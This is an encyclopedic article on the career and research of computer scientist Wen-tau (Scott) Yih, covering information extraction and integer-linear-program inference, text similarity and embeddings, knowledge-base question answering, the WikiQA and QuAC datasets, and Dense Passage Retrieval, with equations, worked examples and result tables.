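# Wen-tau (Scott) Yih: career and research from Illinois to Meta

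## Who is Wen-tau Yih, and what did he work on with Dan Roth at Illinois?

Wen-tau Yih, who also publishes as Scott Yih, is a computer scientist who works on question answering, finding relevant text in large collections, and the factual accuracy of what language models write. He is a research scientist in Seattle at FAIR, the Fundamental AI Research group within Meta Superintelligence Labs, and an affiliate professor at the University of Washington. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main learned society of his field, named him a Fellow in 2024. With eleven others, he co-wrote the 2020 paper on retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a language model uses retrieved documents to write an answer. On his website, Yih says he now works on groups of AI agents that carry out research.

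The table follows the CVs of Yih (2018) and Yih (2019), which keep his three Microsoft posts apart.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1995 | B.S., computer science and information engineering, National Taiwan University |
| 1997 | M.S., same subject and university |
| 2005 | Ph.D., computer science, University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign |
| 2005–2006 | Postdoctoral researcher, Microsoft Research |
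| 2006–2015 | Researcher, Microsoft Research |
| 2015–2017 | Senior researcher, Microsoft Research |
| 2017–2019 | Principal research scientist, Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence |
| 2019–present | Research scientist, Facebook AI Research (now FAIR, at Meta) |

Most of his research concerns getting facts out of text, and a few terms come up repeatedly. Information extraction means finding names, relations and other facts in text and putting them into structured form, such as a list of companies with their headquarters. Question answering means returning the answer itself instead of a search engine's page of links. Retrieval means finding the documents or passages in a large collection that are relevant to a question. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, text or entity, so that similar items have similar numbers. A language model is a program trained on a large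 body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it generate text.

Yih first worked on information extraction, the subject of his master's thesis in Taipei, *Template-based Information Extraction from Tree-structured HTML Documents*. HTML, the markup language of web pages, nests elements inside one another to form a tree, so a template can specify where in the tree to find an item. He and J. Hsu published a paper on the same subject at the 1997 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He also wrote programming manuals during these years. The first, on Visual Basic, came out in 1994, a year before he received his bachelor's degree, and three books on Java followed between 1996 and 2000, all with co-authors.

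### The dissertation

At Illinois, Yih worked with Dan Roth, a specialist in machine learning and language who taught there from 1997 until he moved to the University of Pennsylvania in 2017 (Roth, 2024). Roth chaired the committee for Yih's doctoral dissertation, *Learning and Inference for Information Extraction* (2005), which examines what information to give a learning algorithm and what to do when several learned programs give conflicting results.

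The learned programs are classifiers, which assign an item a label, such as "person" or "location", based on its features. These are mostly yes-or-no facts about the item. Simple features describe a single word, such as whether it begins with a capital letter or ends in "-ing". But many useful clues are relations between parts of a sentence, such as whether a phrase directly follows a job title. The traditional tool for learning from such clues was inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules. Yih instead developed a language for describing relations in the data and used it to generate features automatically. Each relational pattern becomes an ordinary feature that any standard learning algorithm can use. Roth and Yih (2001), in *Relational Learning via Propositional Algorithms*, had already tried the idea on information extraction. They reported better results than existing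 methods and speeds orders of magnitude higher.

Even with good features, classifiers make mistakes, and when several classifiers label the same sentence, those mistakes can make their labels contradict each other. The other half of the dissertation resolves these contradictions with global inference, which chooses all the labels in a text together so that they obey stated constraints. Yih gave two ways of doing this, one with a Bayesian network (a graph of variables whose probabilities depend on each other) and one with an integer linear program. He and his colleagues went on to use the integer linear program for other tasks.

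### Global inference as an integer linear program

Roth and Yih published the method in 2004 in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*, which applied it to names and the relations between them. The paper opens with a deliberately awkward sentence about a man named Oswald who is killed at JFK by an assassin named R. U. KFJ. JFK is a place here, but a classifier that looks only at the neighbouring words could easily label it a person. Because the sentence is about a killing, a program could use the fact that killer and victim are both people to work out what each name refers to.

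There are too many combinations of labels to try them all. A sentence with five names has 20 ordered pairs of names, so with the four entity labels and six relation labels (including "none") of the 2004 experiments, it has about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ possible labellings. Roth and Yih therefore rewrote the problem as an integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation problem for which fast commercial solvers existed. The goal in such a program is to minimise a weighted sum of whole-number variables, subject to constraints that are linear equations or inequalities.

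Here every variable is 0 or 1. For each entity $E$ and label $e$, the variable $x_{E,e}$ equals 1 if $E$ gets the label $e$. For each relation $R$ between two entities and each label $r$, $x_{R,r}$ works the same way. A further set, $x_{R,r,E,e}$, equals 1 when $R$ has label $r$ and its argument $E$ has label $e$ at once. These joint variables are needed because whether two labels fit together depends on the pair, and a product of two variables would not be linear. With $E_1$ and $E_2$ as the first and second arguments of $R$, the objective is

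$$\min \sum_{E,e} c_E(e)\,x_{E,e} + \sum_{R,r} c_R(r)\,x_{R,r} + \sum_{R,r,e}\left[d_1(r,e)\,x_{R,r,E_1,e} + d_2(r,e)\,x_{R,r,E_2,e}\right]$$

subject to

$$\sum_e x_{E,e}=1,\qquad \sum_r x_{R,r}=1,\qquad x_{E,e}=\sum_r x_{R,r,E,e},\qquad x_{R,r}=\sum_e x_{R,r,E,e}.$$

The term $c$ for a label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave it, so less likely labels have higher values. The terms $d_1$ and $d_2$ are zero where an entity label suits a relation and infinite where it does not (in practice, a very large number). The first two equations give each entity and each relation exactly one label, and the others keep the joint variables consistent with the single ones. Adding negative logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the solution with the lowest total is the most probable combination of labels that breaks no rule.

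Suppose, as an invented example, that one classifier gives the name "Elizabeth" a probability of 0.55 of being a location and 0.45 of being a person. Another gives the relation between Elizabeth and a second name, which is certainly a person's, a probability of 0.7 of being "spouse" and 0.3 of being no relation. The program adds the negative natural logarithms of the two probabilities for each pair of labels and picks the permitted pair with the lowest total. Location with spouse combines the most likely label from each classifier and has the lowest total, 0.95, but the constraint excludes it because a spouse must be a person. Of the remaining pairs, person with spouse totals 0.80 + 0.36 = 1.16, location with no relation totals 0.60 + 1.20 = 1.80, and person with no relation totals 2.00. The program therefore picks person with spouse, overruling the entity classifier. If that classifier had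 given "location" a probability above 0.70, the program would have picked location with no relation instead.

Roth and Yih tested the method on 1,437 sentences from news articles, which they had annotated themselves. They compared it with separate classifiers and with the usual pipeline, in which the entity classifier runs first and the relation classifier treats its output as correct. As a rough upper limit, they also trained classifiers that received the correct relation labels when predicting entities, or the correct entity labels when predicting relations. The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels found) on a scale from 0 to 100.

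| Relation | Separate classifiers | Pipeline | Global inference | Correct labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Located in | 48.2 | 51.4 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| Works for | 46.4 | 47.5 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Organisation based in | 50.6 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 60.7 |
| Lives in | 48.3 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 58.8 |
| Kills | 77.6 | 79.6 | 81.7 | 78.2 |

Entity labels also improved, by 0.9 to 2.2 points, which a pipeline cannot achieve because it never revisits its first step. The relation gains were uneven and came mostly from precision. For "works for", precision rose from 51.6 to 72.9 while recall fell from 42.1 to 40.4. The test was also easier than ordinary text, since every sentence contained at least one relation and Roth and Yih supplied the name boundaries.

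They gave more weight to how often a correctly identified relation came with a wrong label on one of the names involved. With separate classifiers or a pipeline, this happened for 5% to 25% of such relations, but they found no cases with global inference.

The program applies the constraints only when it makes its decision, so a user can add one without retraining. Roth and Yih tested this by simulating the question "who killed whom?". They added one equation specifying that the sentence contained a killing, and the F1 score for that relation rose to 86.2. Roth's group had already built question-answering systems for the 2001 and 2002 Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. Yih was one of nine authors in 2001 and one of eight in 2002.

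### Semantic role labelling

Yih, Vasin Punyakanok and Dav Zimak, all in Roth's group, soon applied the method to semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom. In the sentence "I left my pearls to my daughter-in-law in my will", a program has to mark "I" as the one who leaves, "my pearls" as the thing left and "my daughter-in-law" as the beneficiary.

Their program first finds phrases that might fill a role, then scores each phrase for each role, and finally picks the set of labels with the highest total score that satisfies the constraints. Some constraints are structural, such as that two arguments of a verb cannot overlap and that a verb has at most one leaver. Others come from a dictionary of verbs, under which "stalk", for example, can take only two kinds of core argument. Each constraint can be written as a short sum. For example, the variables for the "leaver"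 label, added over all phrases, must come to no more than 1. In *Semantic Role Labeling via Integer Linear Programming Inference* (2004), Punyakanok, Roth and colleagues reported an F1 of 67.13 on their development data with only the ban on overlaps, and 68.26 with the full set of constraints. They scored 66.39 on the test data of that year's shared task, a competition held by the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL), where the best entry scored 69.49.

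A year later, in 2005, the group's entry, by Peter Koomen, Punyakanok, Roth and Yih, came first of 19. Punyakanok, Roth and Yih later explained why in *The Importance of Syntactic Parsing and Inference in Semantic Role Labeling* (2008). Their program took its candidate phrases from a parser, which is software that works out the grammatical tree of a sentence, and it could not recover any phrase the parser missed. One parser's candidates included 86% of the true arguments and a second parser's included 81%, but together they included 91%. So the team ran its system on six different parses of each sentence, averaged the resulting probabilities, and used the integer linear program to resolve disagreements. On the development data, the best single version scored 74.76 and the combination scored 77.35.

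That gain is several times the 0.5 to 1 point that Punyakanok and colleagues attributed to the linguistic constraints alone. The win therefore owed more to using integer programming to merge systems than to the grammatical knowledge written into it. The winning entry also did worse on text from outside the *Wall Street Journal*, the source of its training data. It scored 79.44 on *Journal* text and 67.75 on text from the Brown corpus, a collection of general American prose.

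### Costs, and what neural models kept

People have to write the constraints, and some valid sentences break them. For example, "I left my pearls to my daughter and my gold to my son" has two gifts and two beneficiaries, which violates the rule against duplicate roles. Punyakanok and colleagues knew this but kept the rule absolute because it almost always holds. Most of their constraints also work by forbidding labels. If the program finds no arguments in a sentence, it violates no constraints, so the constraints do little for phrases that the classifiers have missed.

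Computing time turned out to be a small problem, even though integer linear programming is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as problems grow. The usual shortcut is to let the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve but can produce useless answers, such as half a label. In the thousands of cases that Roth and Yih ran, this shortcut always produced whole numbers, though they had no proof that it would. For role labelling, Punyakanok and colleagues needed about ten minutes to process 4,305 sentences on an 800 MHz Pentium III.

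Yih lists the 2004 paper with Roth as a nominee for the test-of-time award at the 2018 meeting of the ACL's North American chapter. By then neural networks had replaced most of the other parts of the system in which the method was used. They learn their own features from text, so they don't need hand-designed features or six parses of every sentence, and they score far higher. HyperAI's leaderboard *Semantic Role Labeling On Conll 2005* lists F1 scores from 86.0 to 89.54 for later neural systems, but doesn't specify which test set they are for. Some of these systems still decide on labels jointly. The deep network that Luheng He, Kenton Lee, Mike Lewis and Luke Zettlemoyer built for the task in 2017 ends by searching for the best sequence of labels under hard constraints. The search uses dynamic programming, an older technique for sequences that Roth and Yih had set aside in 2004 because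 it could not handle their more general constraints.

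## What did he work on in twelve years at Microsoft Research?

Yih joined Microsoft Research in 2005 with a doctorate on extracting facts from text and spent much of the next five years on email and advertising. Matching advertisements to searches led him to the general problem of determining whether two texts mean the same thing. From there he moved to embeddings and then to question answering.

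### Spam, advertisements and short texts

In 2006 Yih worked with Joshua Goodman and Geoff Hulten on spam filters that rarely delete genuine mail, a mistake that does more harm than letting some spam through. He then turned to "grey mail", such as newsletters, which some people want and others regard as spam. At least two of the nine patents on his 2018 CV concern spam, and in 2009 he was program co-chair of the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam. He also worked with Goodman and Vitor Carvalho on extracting keywords from web pages for advertising systems.

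Search advertising has to compare very short texts. The usual method turns each text into a term vector, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary. An entry is larger if the word is frequent in the text and rare elsewhere, a weighting known as TF-IDF. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This works poorly for queries of two or three words, which may mean the same thing without sharing any words. An existing remedy was to send each text to a search engine and compare the pages it returned. In *Improving Similarity Measures for Short Segments of Text* (2007), Yih and Christopher Meek replaced the TF-IDF weights in this method with weights based on relevance, and improved it further with machine learning. Their versions beat the best existing measures at suggesting related queries.

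In *Learning Term-weighting Functions for Similarity Measures* (2009), Yih replaced the fixed formula with one learned from labelled pairs of texts. In *Similarity Models for Ad Relevance Measures* (2010), Yih and Jiang applied learned weights to advertisements, alongside a method that projects term vectors into a smaller space.

### Learning a space for texts

Projection became the subject of a paper with Kristina Toutanova, John Platt and Meek, which won the best paper award at CoNLL 2011. Yih, Toutanova and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Discriminative Projections for Text Similarity Measures*, give the example of one text with the words "purchase", "used" and "automobile" and another with "buy", "pre-owned" and "car". The cosine of their term vectors is 0, whatever the weights. Their system, S2Net, multiplies each term vector $f$ by a matrix $A$ to get a much shorter vector $g$, and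 compares those instead:

$$g = A^{T}f,\qquad \mathrm{sim}(f_p,f_q)=\frac{g_p\cdot g_q}{\lVert g_p\rVert\,\lVert g_q\rVert}.$$

The paper gives the three words weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the first text and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 in the second. Suppose, for illustration, that $A$ maps "purchase" and "buy" to one entry of the short vector, "used" and "pre-owned" to a second, and the two words for a car to a third. Then the short vectors are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.4), and their cosine is 0.92.

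Older methods, such as latent semantic analysis, also use a projection matrix, but calculate it from the words that tend to occur together. S2Net learns the matrix from examples of what counts as similar. In each step it takes two pairs of texts, one of which should score higher, and calculates the difference $\Delta$ between their similarities. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-10\Delta}\right).$$

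The loss is 0.13 if the right pair scores 0.2 higher than the other pair, and 2.13 if it scores 0.2 lower, in which case training changes $A$ to move the right pair up. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, which suits search because the order of the results matters most there. Yih's later work on dense retrieval also trained embeddings to rank the right text first.

Yih and colleagues first tested S2Net on finding the Spanish Wikipedia article that corresponds to an English one, and the reverse. They trained it on 43,380 matching pairs and used every mismatched combination as a negative example, for about 1.9 billion pairs in all. S2Net ranked the right article first 74.5% of the time, against 72.6% for the best earlier method. With 500 numbers per document, it did as well as that method did with 2,000.

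The advertising test used 567,744 pairs of queries and ads from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which people had labelled for relevance. Each method's score was the probability that it rated a relevant pair above an irrelevant one. S2Net scored 0.892 and plain TF-IDF vectors 0.861, while the other seven methods scored lower than TF-IDF. In slides for the conference talk, Yih (2011) reported a 14.2% gain in bad ads caught. Part of S2Net's advantage came from the training data, because most of the rival methods could not learn from pairs labelled irrelevant. S2Net was slow to train. In the Wikipedia experiment, with 1,000 numbers per document, training took about 80 rounds of 48 minutes each, or 64 hours, compared with two or three hours for the older projection methods.

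### Word analogies

S2Net needs labelled pairs, but a neural language model learns embeddings for words simply by predicting text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, who had been an intern at Microsoft, published a paper with Yih and Geoffrey Zweig showing that simple arithmetic on such embeddings could solve analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", a program subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adds the vector for "woman", and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Ideally this is "queen". In general, for $a:a^*::b:b^*$, the test checks whether

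$$b + (a^*-a)\approx b^*.$$

The best embeddings scored almost 40% on the paper's questions about grammar, such as those on the comparative forms of adjectives. Guessing would score close to zero, since any word in the vocabulary can be the answer. Mikolov and others published a larger set of analogies with the word2vec embeddings the same year, and analogy questions became a standard way to evaluate embeddings.

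Its critics argued that a program can often get the right answer without using the analogy. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) ran the larger test on word2vec embeddings. The usual procedure excludes the three words in the question as answers. When Linzen removed this rule, the nearest word was $b$ in 93% of cases, so the program would answer "woman" instead of "queen". With the rule, accuracy was about 60%, but ignoring $a$ and $a^*$ and returning the nearest neighbour of $b$ still scored about 24%. For plurals this shortcut scored 70%, and even moving in the opposite direction from the analogy scored 45%. Reversing the questions should not change accuracy if the direction between the words is consistent, but accuracy on pairs of US cities and states fell from 69% to 17%.

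Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explained these results by breaking the score into parts. Ignoring the lengths of the vectors, and writing $o_a=a^*-a$ and $o_b=b^*-b$ for the two offsets, the score of the right answer is

$$(b+o_a)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* + o_a\cdot o_b + o_a\cdot b.$$

Only $o_a\cdot o_b$ measures whether the two pairs differ in the same direction. It is usually much smaller than $b\cdot b^*$, the similarity between the words $b$ and $b^*$. *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022) reached a similar conclusion with GloVe, another set of embeddings.

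A weaker form of the original finding still holds, however. Fournier and colleagues compared the offsets of true pairs, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, with those of shuffled pairs, such as France–Beijing and China–Paris. In several popular embeddings, the true offsets were more parallel to each other. So the embeddings do encode relations between words, but a high score on the analogy test is poor evidence of how well they do so.

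### DistMult: embeddings for facts

Yih and his colleagues also used embeddings to fill gaps in knowledge bases, which are databases that store each fact as two entities and the relation between them, such as (Paris, capital of, France). *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014) compares several ways of scoring whether a fact is true. Bishan Yang, a doctoral student at Cornell, did the work as an intern, with Yih, Xiaodong He, Jianfeng Gao and Li Deng. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2015.

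The simplest of their models, DistMult, gives each entity and each relation a vector of the same length. It multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products:

$$\mathrm{score}(s,r,o)=\sum_i s_i\,r_i\,o_i.$$

To train it, they replaced the subject or object of each known fact with a random entity and adjusted the vectors until the true fact scored at least 1 higher than the altered one. They then removed one entity from each test fact and ranked every entity as a possible replacement. The table shows how often the removed entity ranked in the top ten, on a sample of the Freebase knowledge base and on WordNet, a database of English words.

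| Model | How it represents a relation | Freebase | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Tensor Network | several matrices and a non-linear layer | 41.4% | 66.1% |
| Bilinear | a full matrix | 51.9% | 92.8% |
| TransE | a vector that it adds | 53.9% | 90.9% |
| DistMult | a vector that it multiplies | 57.7% | 94.2% |

The most complex model did worst, which Yang and colleagues attributed to overfitting, meaning that it had learned peculiarities of the training facts. With entity vectors of 100 numbers, a full matrix takes 10,000 numbers per relation, while DistMult takes 100. The paper's headline result was 73.2% on the more frequent Freebase relations, against 54.7% for TransE, but most of that lead came from two additions to the basic DistMult model. The basic model scored 58.5%, a non-linear step raised this to 63.3%, and starting from entity vectors already trained on other text raised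 it to 73.2%.

DistMult's simplicity also causes its main fault, which is that it treats every relation as if it worked in both directions, as "married to" does. With invented vectors of (1, 2) for Paris, (3, 1) for "capital of" and (2, 1) for France, the score for Paris being the capital of France is 1×3×2 + 2×1×1 = 8. The score for France being the capital of Paris is 2×3×1 + 1×1×2, which is also 8 because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

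Yang and colleagues acknowledged that DistMult has trouble distinguishing a relation from its inverse, but this barely lowered its score on the test. *Analysis of the Impact of Negative Sampling on Link Prediction* (2017) attributes DistMult's good results on the Freebase sample to a shortage of one-way facts in the test data. The test also replaces only one entity at a time, so a model never has to choose between a fact and its reverse. The fault matters more for relations between entities of the same kind. When DistMult is used to find Anna's children, Anna's mother will also score highly.

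Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, solved the problem with complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, a multiple of $i=\sqrt{-1}$. Their model, ComplEx, works like DistMult, except that it flips the sign of the imaginary part of the object's vector before multiplying and keeps only the real part of the total. For example, suppose each vector has a single entry, with Paris as 1, France as $i$ and "capital of" as $i$. Then "Paris is the capital of France" scores $i\times1\times(-i)=1$, and "France is the capital of Paris" scores $i\times i\times1=-1$. A relation whose vector is entirely real still gets the same score in both directions, so ComplEx can handle both symmetric and asymmetric relations. SimplE, another successor, learns two embeddings for each entity, according to *Knowledge Graph Embeddings with Representing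 Relations as Annular Sectors* (2025).

Yang and colleagues also used the embeddings to find rules, such as that someone born in a city has the nationality of the city's country. They multiplied the embeddings of "born in city" and "city in country" and looked for relations with an embedding similar to the product. For two-step rules, this gave more accurate predictions than AMIE, a leading program that searches the facts themselves, and took two minutes compared with AMIE's nine. For the three-step rules with the highest confidence, full matrices worked better than DistMult. DistMult gives the same product whatever the order of the steps, so it can't distinguish the mother of someone's employer from the employer of their mother.

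### STAGG: building a query in stages

Answering a question from a knowledge base requires semantic parsing, which turns ordinary language into a formal query that a computer can run. Freebase contained more than 46 million topics and 2.6 billion facts, so the number of possible queries was enormous. In *Semantic Parsing via Staged Query Graph Generation* (2015), Yih, Ming-Wei Chang, He and Gao presented a system that built the query one piece at a time and used the knowledge base at each stage to rule out most of the options. The system became known as STAGG, and the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at that year's ACL conference.

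Their example is "Who first voiced Meg on Family Guy?" In Freebase, the television series is linked to a separate node for each piece of casting, which records the actor, the character and the start date. STAGG works through the question as follows:

1. It looks for entities that the question might be about and finds the series *Family Guy* and the character Meg Griffin. It keeps up to ten candidates, in case the best-looking one is wrong.
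2. Starting from *Family Guy*, it considers only the relations that Freebase has for that entity, such as cast and actor, or genre. A neural network picks cast and actor as the best match for the question. Run at this point, the query would return every actor in the series.
3. It adds Meg Griffin as a condition on the casting node, which leaves Lacey Chabert and Mila Kunis.
4. The word "first" allows it to add a function that picks the earliest date. Chabert started on 31 January 1999 and Kunis on 26 December, so the answer is Chabert.

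The neural network in the second step builds on the idea behind S2Net. It converts the question, with the entity's name removed, and each chain of relations into vectors, then compares the vectors by cosine similarity. It has more layers than S2Net and represents words as overlapping groups of three letters, so a misspelt word still gets a similar vector. The data contained questions and answers but no queries, so the team found training examples by tracing the paths in Freebase between the entity in a question and its known answer.

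STAGG scores partial queries as it builds them and can return to one it had ranked lower, so it can recover from an early mistake. This had also been the purpose of global inference. On WebQuestions, a standard set of questions answerable from Freebase, Yih and colleagues reported an F1 score of 52.5, 7.2 points above the best earlier method. Many answers were still wrong or incomplete, and STAGG could not answer a question if the answer was not in Freebase.

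### WikiQA: questions without answers

Text covers far more than a knowledge base, but the data for testing question answering on text had a flaw. Most researchers used questions from the TREC evaluations, in which Yih had taken part at Illinois. *WIKIQA* (Yang, Yih and Meek, 2015) pointed out that editors had written these questions and that the candidate sentences had been chosen because they shared words with the questions. Choosing sentences this way favours programs that merely match words, a weakness Yih had been trying to overcome since 2007.

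Yi Yang, an intern from Georgia Tech, worked with Yih and Meek on a replacement, WikiQA. They took questions that people had typed into Bing and linked each to a Wikipedia page that might contain the answer. They used every sentence in the page's opening summary as a candidate answer, whether or not it shared words with the question, and crowd workers marked the sentences that answered the question. According to Microsoft Research, WikiQA has 3,047 questions and 29,258 sentences, of which 1,473 are answers.

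More than half of the questions have no answer among their candidate sentences. The team kept these questions on purpose, because someone using a search engine doesn't know in advance whether a page has the answer, and a program that always picks the best sentence will often return a wrong one. *WikiQA* (2015) calls the ability to decide whether to answer at all "answer triggering", which researchers could not test with the older data.

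### Colleagues and interns

Yih worked with several colleagues for years. In *Publications*, he lists eleven papers with Meek between 2007 and 2016, ranging from work on short queries to WikiQA. Toutanova gave two tutorials with him on semantic role labelling, in 2006 and 2007, and was still writing papers with him in 2017. Gao and He co-wrote the DistMult and STAGG papers with him and also worked with him on machine translation.

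His 2018 CV names 23 interns he had hosted or co-mentored, and his publication list up to 2020 includes papers with 20 of them. Most of the 20 wrote one or two papers with him, around the time of their internship. The table gives the totals for some of the best-known interns and for those who wrote with him most often.

| Intern | Joint papers to 2020 | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Ming-Wei Chang | 12 | 2008–2018 |
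| Huan Sun | 4 | 2015–2020 |
| Kai-Wei Chang | 3 | 2013–2016 |
| Tomas Mikolov | 2 | 2013 |
| Mohit Iyyer | 2 | 2017–2018 |
| Hannaneh Hajishirzi | 1 | 2010 |
| Xi Victoria Lin | 1 | 2016 |
| Richard Socher | 0 | – |

Ming-Wei Chang became his closest collaborator among them. They first published together in 2008, on spam filtering, and by the time of STAGG, Chang was a colleague at Microsoft Research. Huan Sun kept writing papers with Yih after Yih left Microsoft. Hajishirzi wrote only one paper with him in this period, on detecting near-duplicate documents, but she and Iyyer both worked with him on FActScore, a 2023 paper on checking facts in generated text.

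Several of the interns came from Yih's old research group, led by Dan Roth. Ming-Wei Chang, Kai-Wei Chang, Rajhans Samdani, Chen-Tse Tsai and Subhro Roy all earned their doctorates under him.

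## What did he do at the Allen Institute for AI, and how did he help build retrieval systems at Meta?

Yih left Microsoft in 2017 for the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit in Seattle, where he was a principal research scientist until 2019. He continued to work on question answering there. He also worked on a problem he had encountered with WikiQA, which is that people who can see a text tend to write questions that reuse its words.

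### QuAC: a student and a teacher

QuAC (Question Answering in Context) avoids this by hiding the text from the person asking the questions. Two crowd workers discuss one section of a Wikipedia article. The "student" sees only the section's heading and the article's opening paragraph. The "teacher" can read the whole section, and answers by selecting a short stretch of it or marking the question as unanswerable. In one example from *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), a student asks about the origin of Daffy Duck, learns he first appeared in *Porky's Duck Hunt*, and then asks what he was like "in that episode". A program needs the first answer to understand the second question.

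QuAC has 98,407 questions in 13,594 conversations, and about a fifth of the questions have no answer in the text. The best model scored 60.1 on the test set and people scored 81.1 on F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Without the earlier turns of the conversation, the model scored 50.2. On SQuAD, an older dataset whose question writers could see the text, the same type of model came within 6 points of people. On QuAC, the best model did at least as well as an average person on 55% of questions, but it did so on every question in only 4% of conversations.

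Yih was the fifth of eight authors, and the first four, including his former intern Mohit Iyyer, contributed equally. Other researchers later used QuAC to test general language models, as in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). According to *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025), researchers also used it to test a system that rewrites follow-up questions so that they make sense on their own.

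At the institute, Yih worked with Peter Clark's group on tracking how things change during a process described in text. For instance, a program reading about photosynthesis might have to work out where the water is after each step, even if a sentence doesn't mention it. Yih's 2018 CV lists two papers on this from that year. One, with Bhavana Dalvi as first author, introduced a dataset and models, and the other, with Niket Tandon as first author, added commonsense knowledge.

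### Dense Passage Retrieval

Yih joined Facebook AI Research in 2019. His first major project there was on open-domain question answering, which means answering questions on any subject from a large collection of texts. The usual system had a retriever, which picked out some passages, and a reader, which looked for the answer in them. Retrieval was the weak point, since readers got over 80% of SQuAD questions right when given the correct passage but less than 40% when they relied on a retriever.

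Most retrievers used BM25, a keyword method that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the passage's length. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates BM25's weakness with a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. The passage with the answer calls Sauron a "villain", so BM25 has trouble finding it.

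Their system, DPR, uses dense retrieval, which finds passages by comparing the embedding of a question with the embeddings of passages. It works as follows:

1. It splits Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each.
2. A neural network, the passage encoder, turns each passage into an embedding of 768 numbers. This happens once, in advance, and the results go into an index.
3. When a question arrives, a second network, the question encoder, turns it into an embedding of the same length.
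4. The system scores each passage by the inner product of the two embeddings, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. It returns the passages with the highest scores.

With $E_Q$ and $E_P$ as the two encoders, the score is

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{T}E_P(p).$$

A single network that read the question and a passage together could compare them in more detail, but it would have to run 21 million times for every question. DPR therefore leaves this closer comparison to the reader model, which processes at most 100 passages.

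Both encoders start from BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text. Further training teaches them to give the right passage $p^+$ a higher score than the wrong passages $p^-_j$, by reducing the loss

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}.$$

If the right passage scores 5 and two wrong ones score 3 and 2, the fraction is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. Swapping the 5 and the 3 raises the loss to 2.17.

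Most of the wrong passages are the right passages for other questions. Training handles 128 questions at a time, each with its own right passage, and for each question it treats the other 127 passages as wrong. This takes little extra computation, because the system has to compute those embeddings anyway. S2Net, Yih's 2011 system for comparing texts, used mismatched pairs in the same way, and Karpukhin and colleagues cite it as a precedent. They also added one harder wrong passage per question, which BM25 ranked highly but which didn't contain the answer. On development data, adding these passages raised the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages from 55.8% to 65.8%.

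The table compares DPR with BM25 on five sets of questions. The middle columns show how often at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer, and the last two show how often the complete system answered correctly with each retriever.

| Questions | BM25, top 20 | DPR, top 20 | BM25, answers | DPR, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1% | 78.4% | 32.6% | 41.5% |
| TriviaQA | 66.9% | 79.4% | 52.4% | 56.8% |
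| WebQuestions | 55.0% | 73.2% | 29.9% | 34.6% |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9% | 79.8% | 24.9% | 25.9% |
| SQuAD | 68.8% | 63.2% | 38.1% | 29.8% |

The loss on SQuAD probably stems from the same problem that motivated WikiQA and QuAC. SQuAD's questions share many words with its passages, which favors a keyword method. The passages also come from only about 500 articles, so they make poor training data for searching all of Wikipedia.

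According to *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), the first dense retriever to beat BM25 at this task was ORQA, a 2019 system by Kenton Lee and two of Yih's former Microsoft colleagues, Ming-Wei Chang and Kristina Toutanova. ORQA needed an extra, computationally intensive round of training on Wikipedia text, while DPR needed only pairs of questions and passages, and 1,000 pairs were enough to beat BM25. DPR's system answered 41.5% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for ORQA. Part of this lead came from a better reader, since BM25 with DPR's reader scored 32.6%.

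Karpukhin and Barlas Oğuz, the first two of the eight authors, contributed equally. Yih is the last.

### Does it carry over to new subjects?

In an encouraging first test of this, Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR on Natural Questions alone and tried it on two other question sets. Its top 20 passages contained an answer for 69.9% of WebQuestions and 86.3% of CuratedTREC questions, 3 to 5 points below the best DPR results on those sets but well above BM25. However, both sets consist of short factual questions about Wikipedia subjects, much like the training data.

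By 2022, Yih and his colleagues at Meta acknowledged that dense retrievers still did worse than BM25 at matching rare names and distinctive phrases, and on unfamiliar kinds of data. In *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, Xilun Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a second dense model to imitate a keyword method and combined it with an ordinary dense model. The combination beat the leading dense and keyword retrievers, including on BEIR, a benchmark for unfamiliar data.

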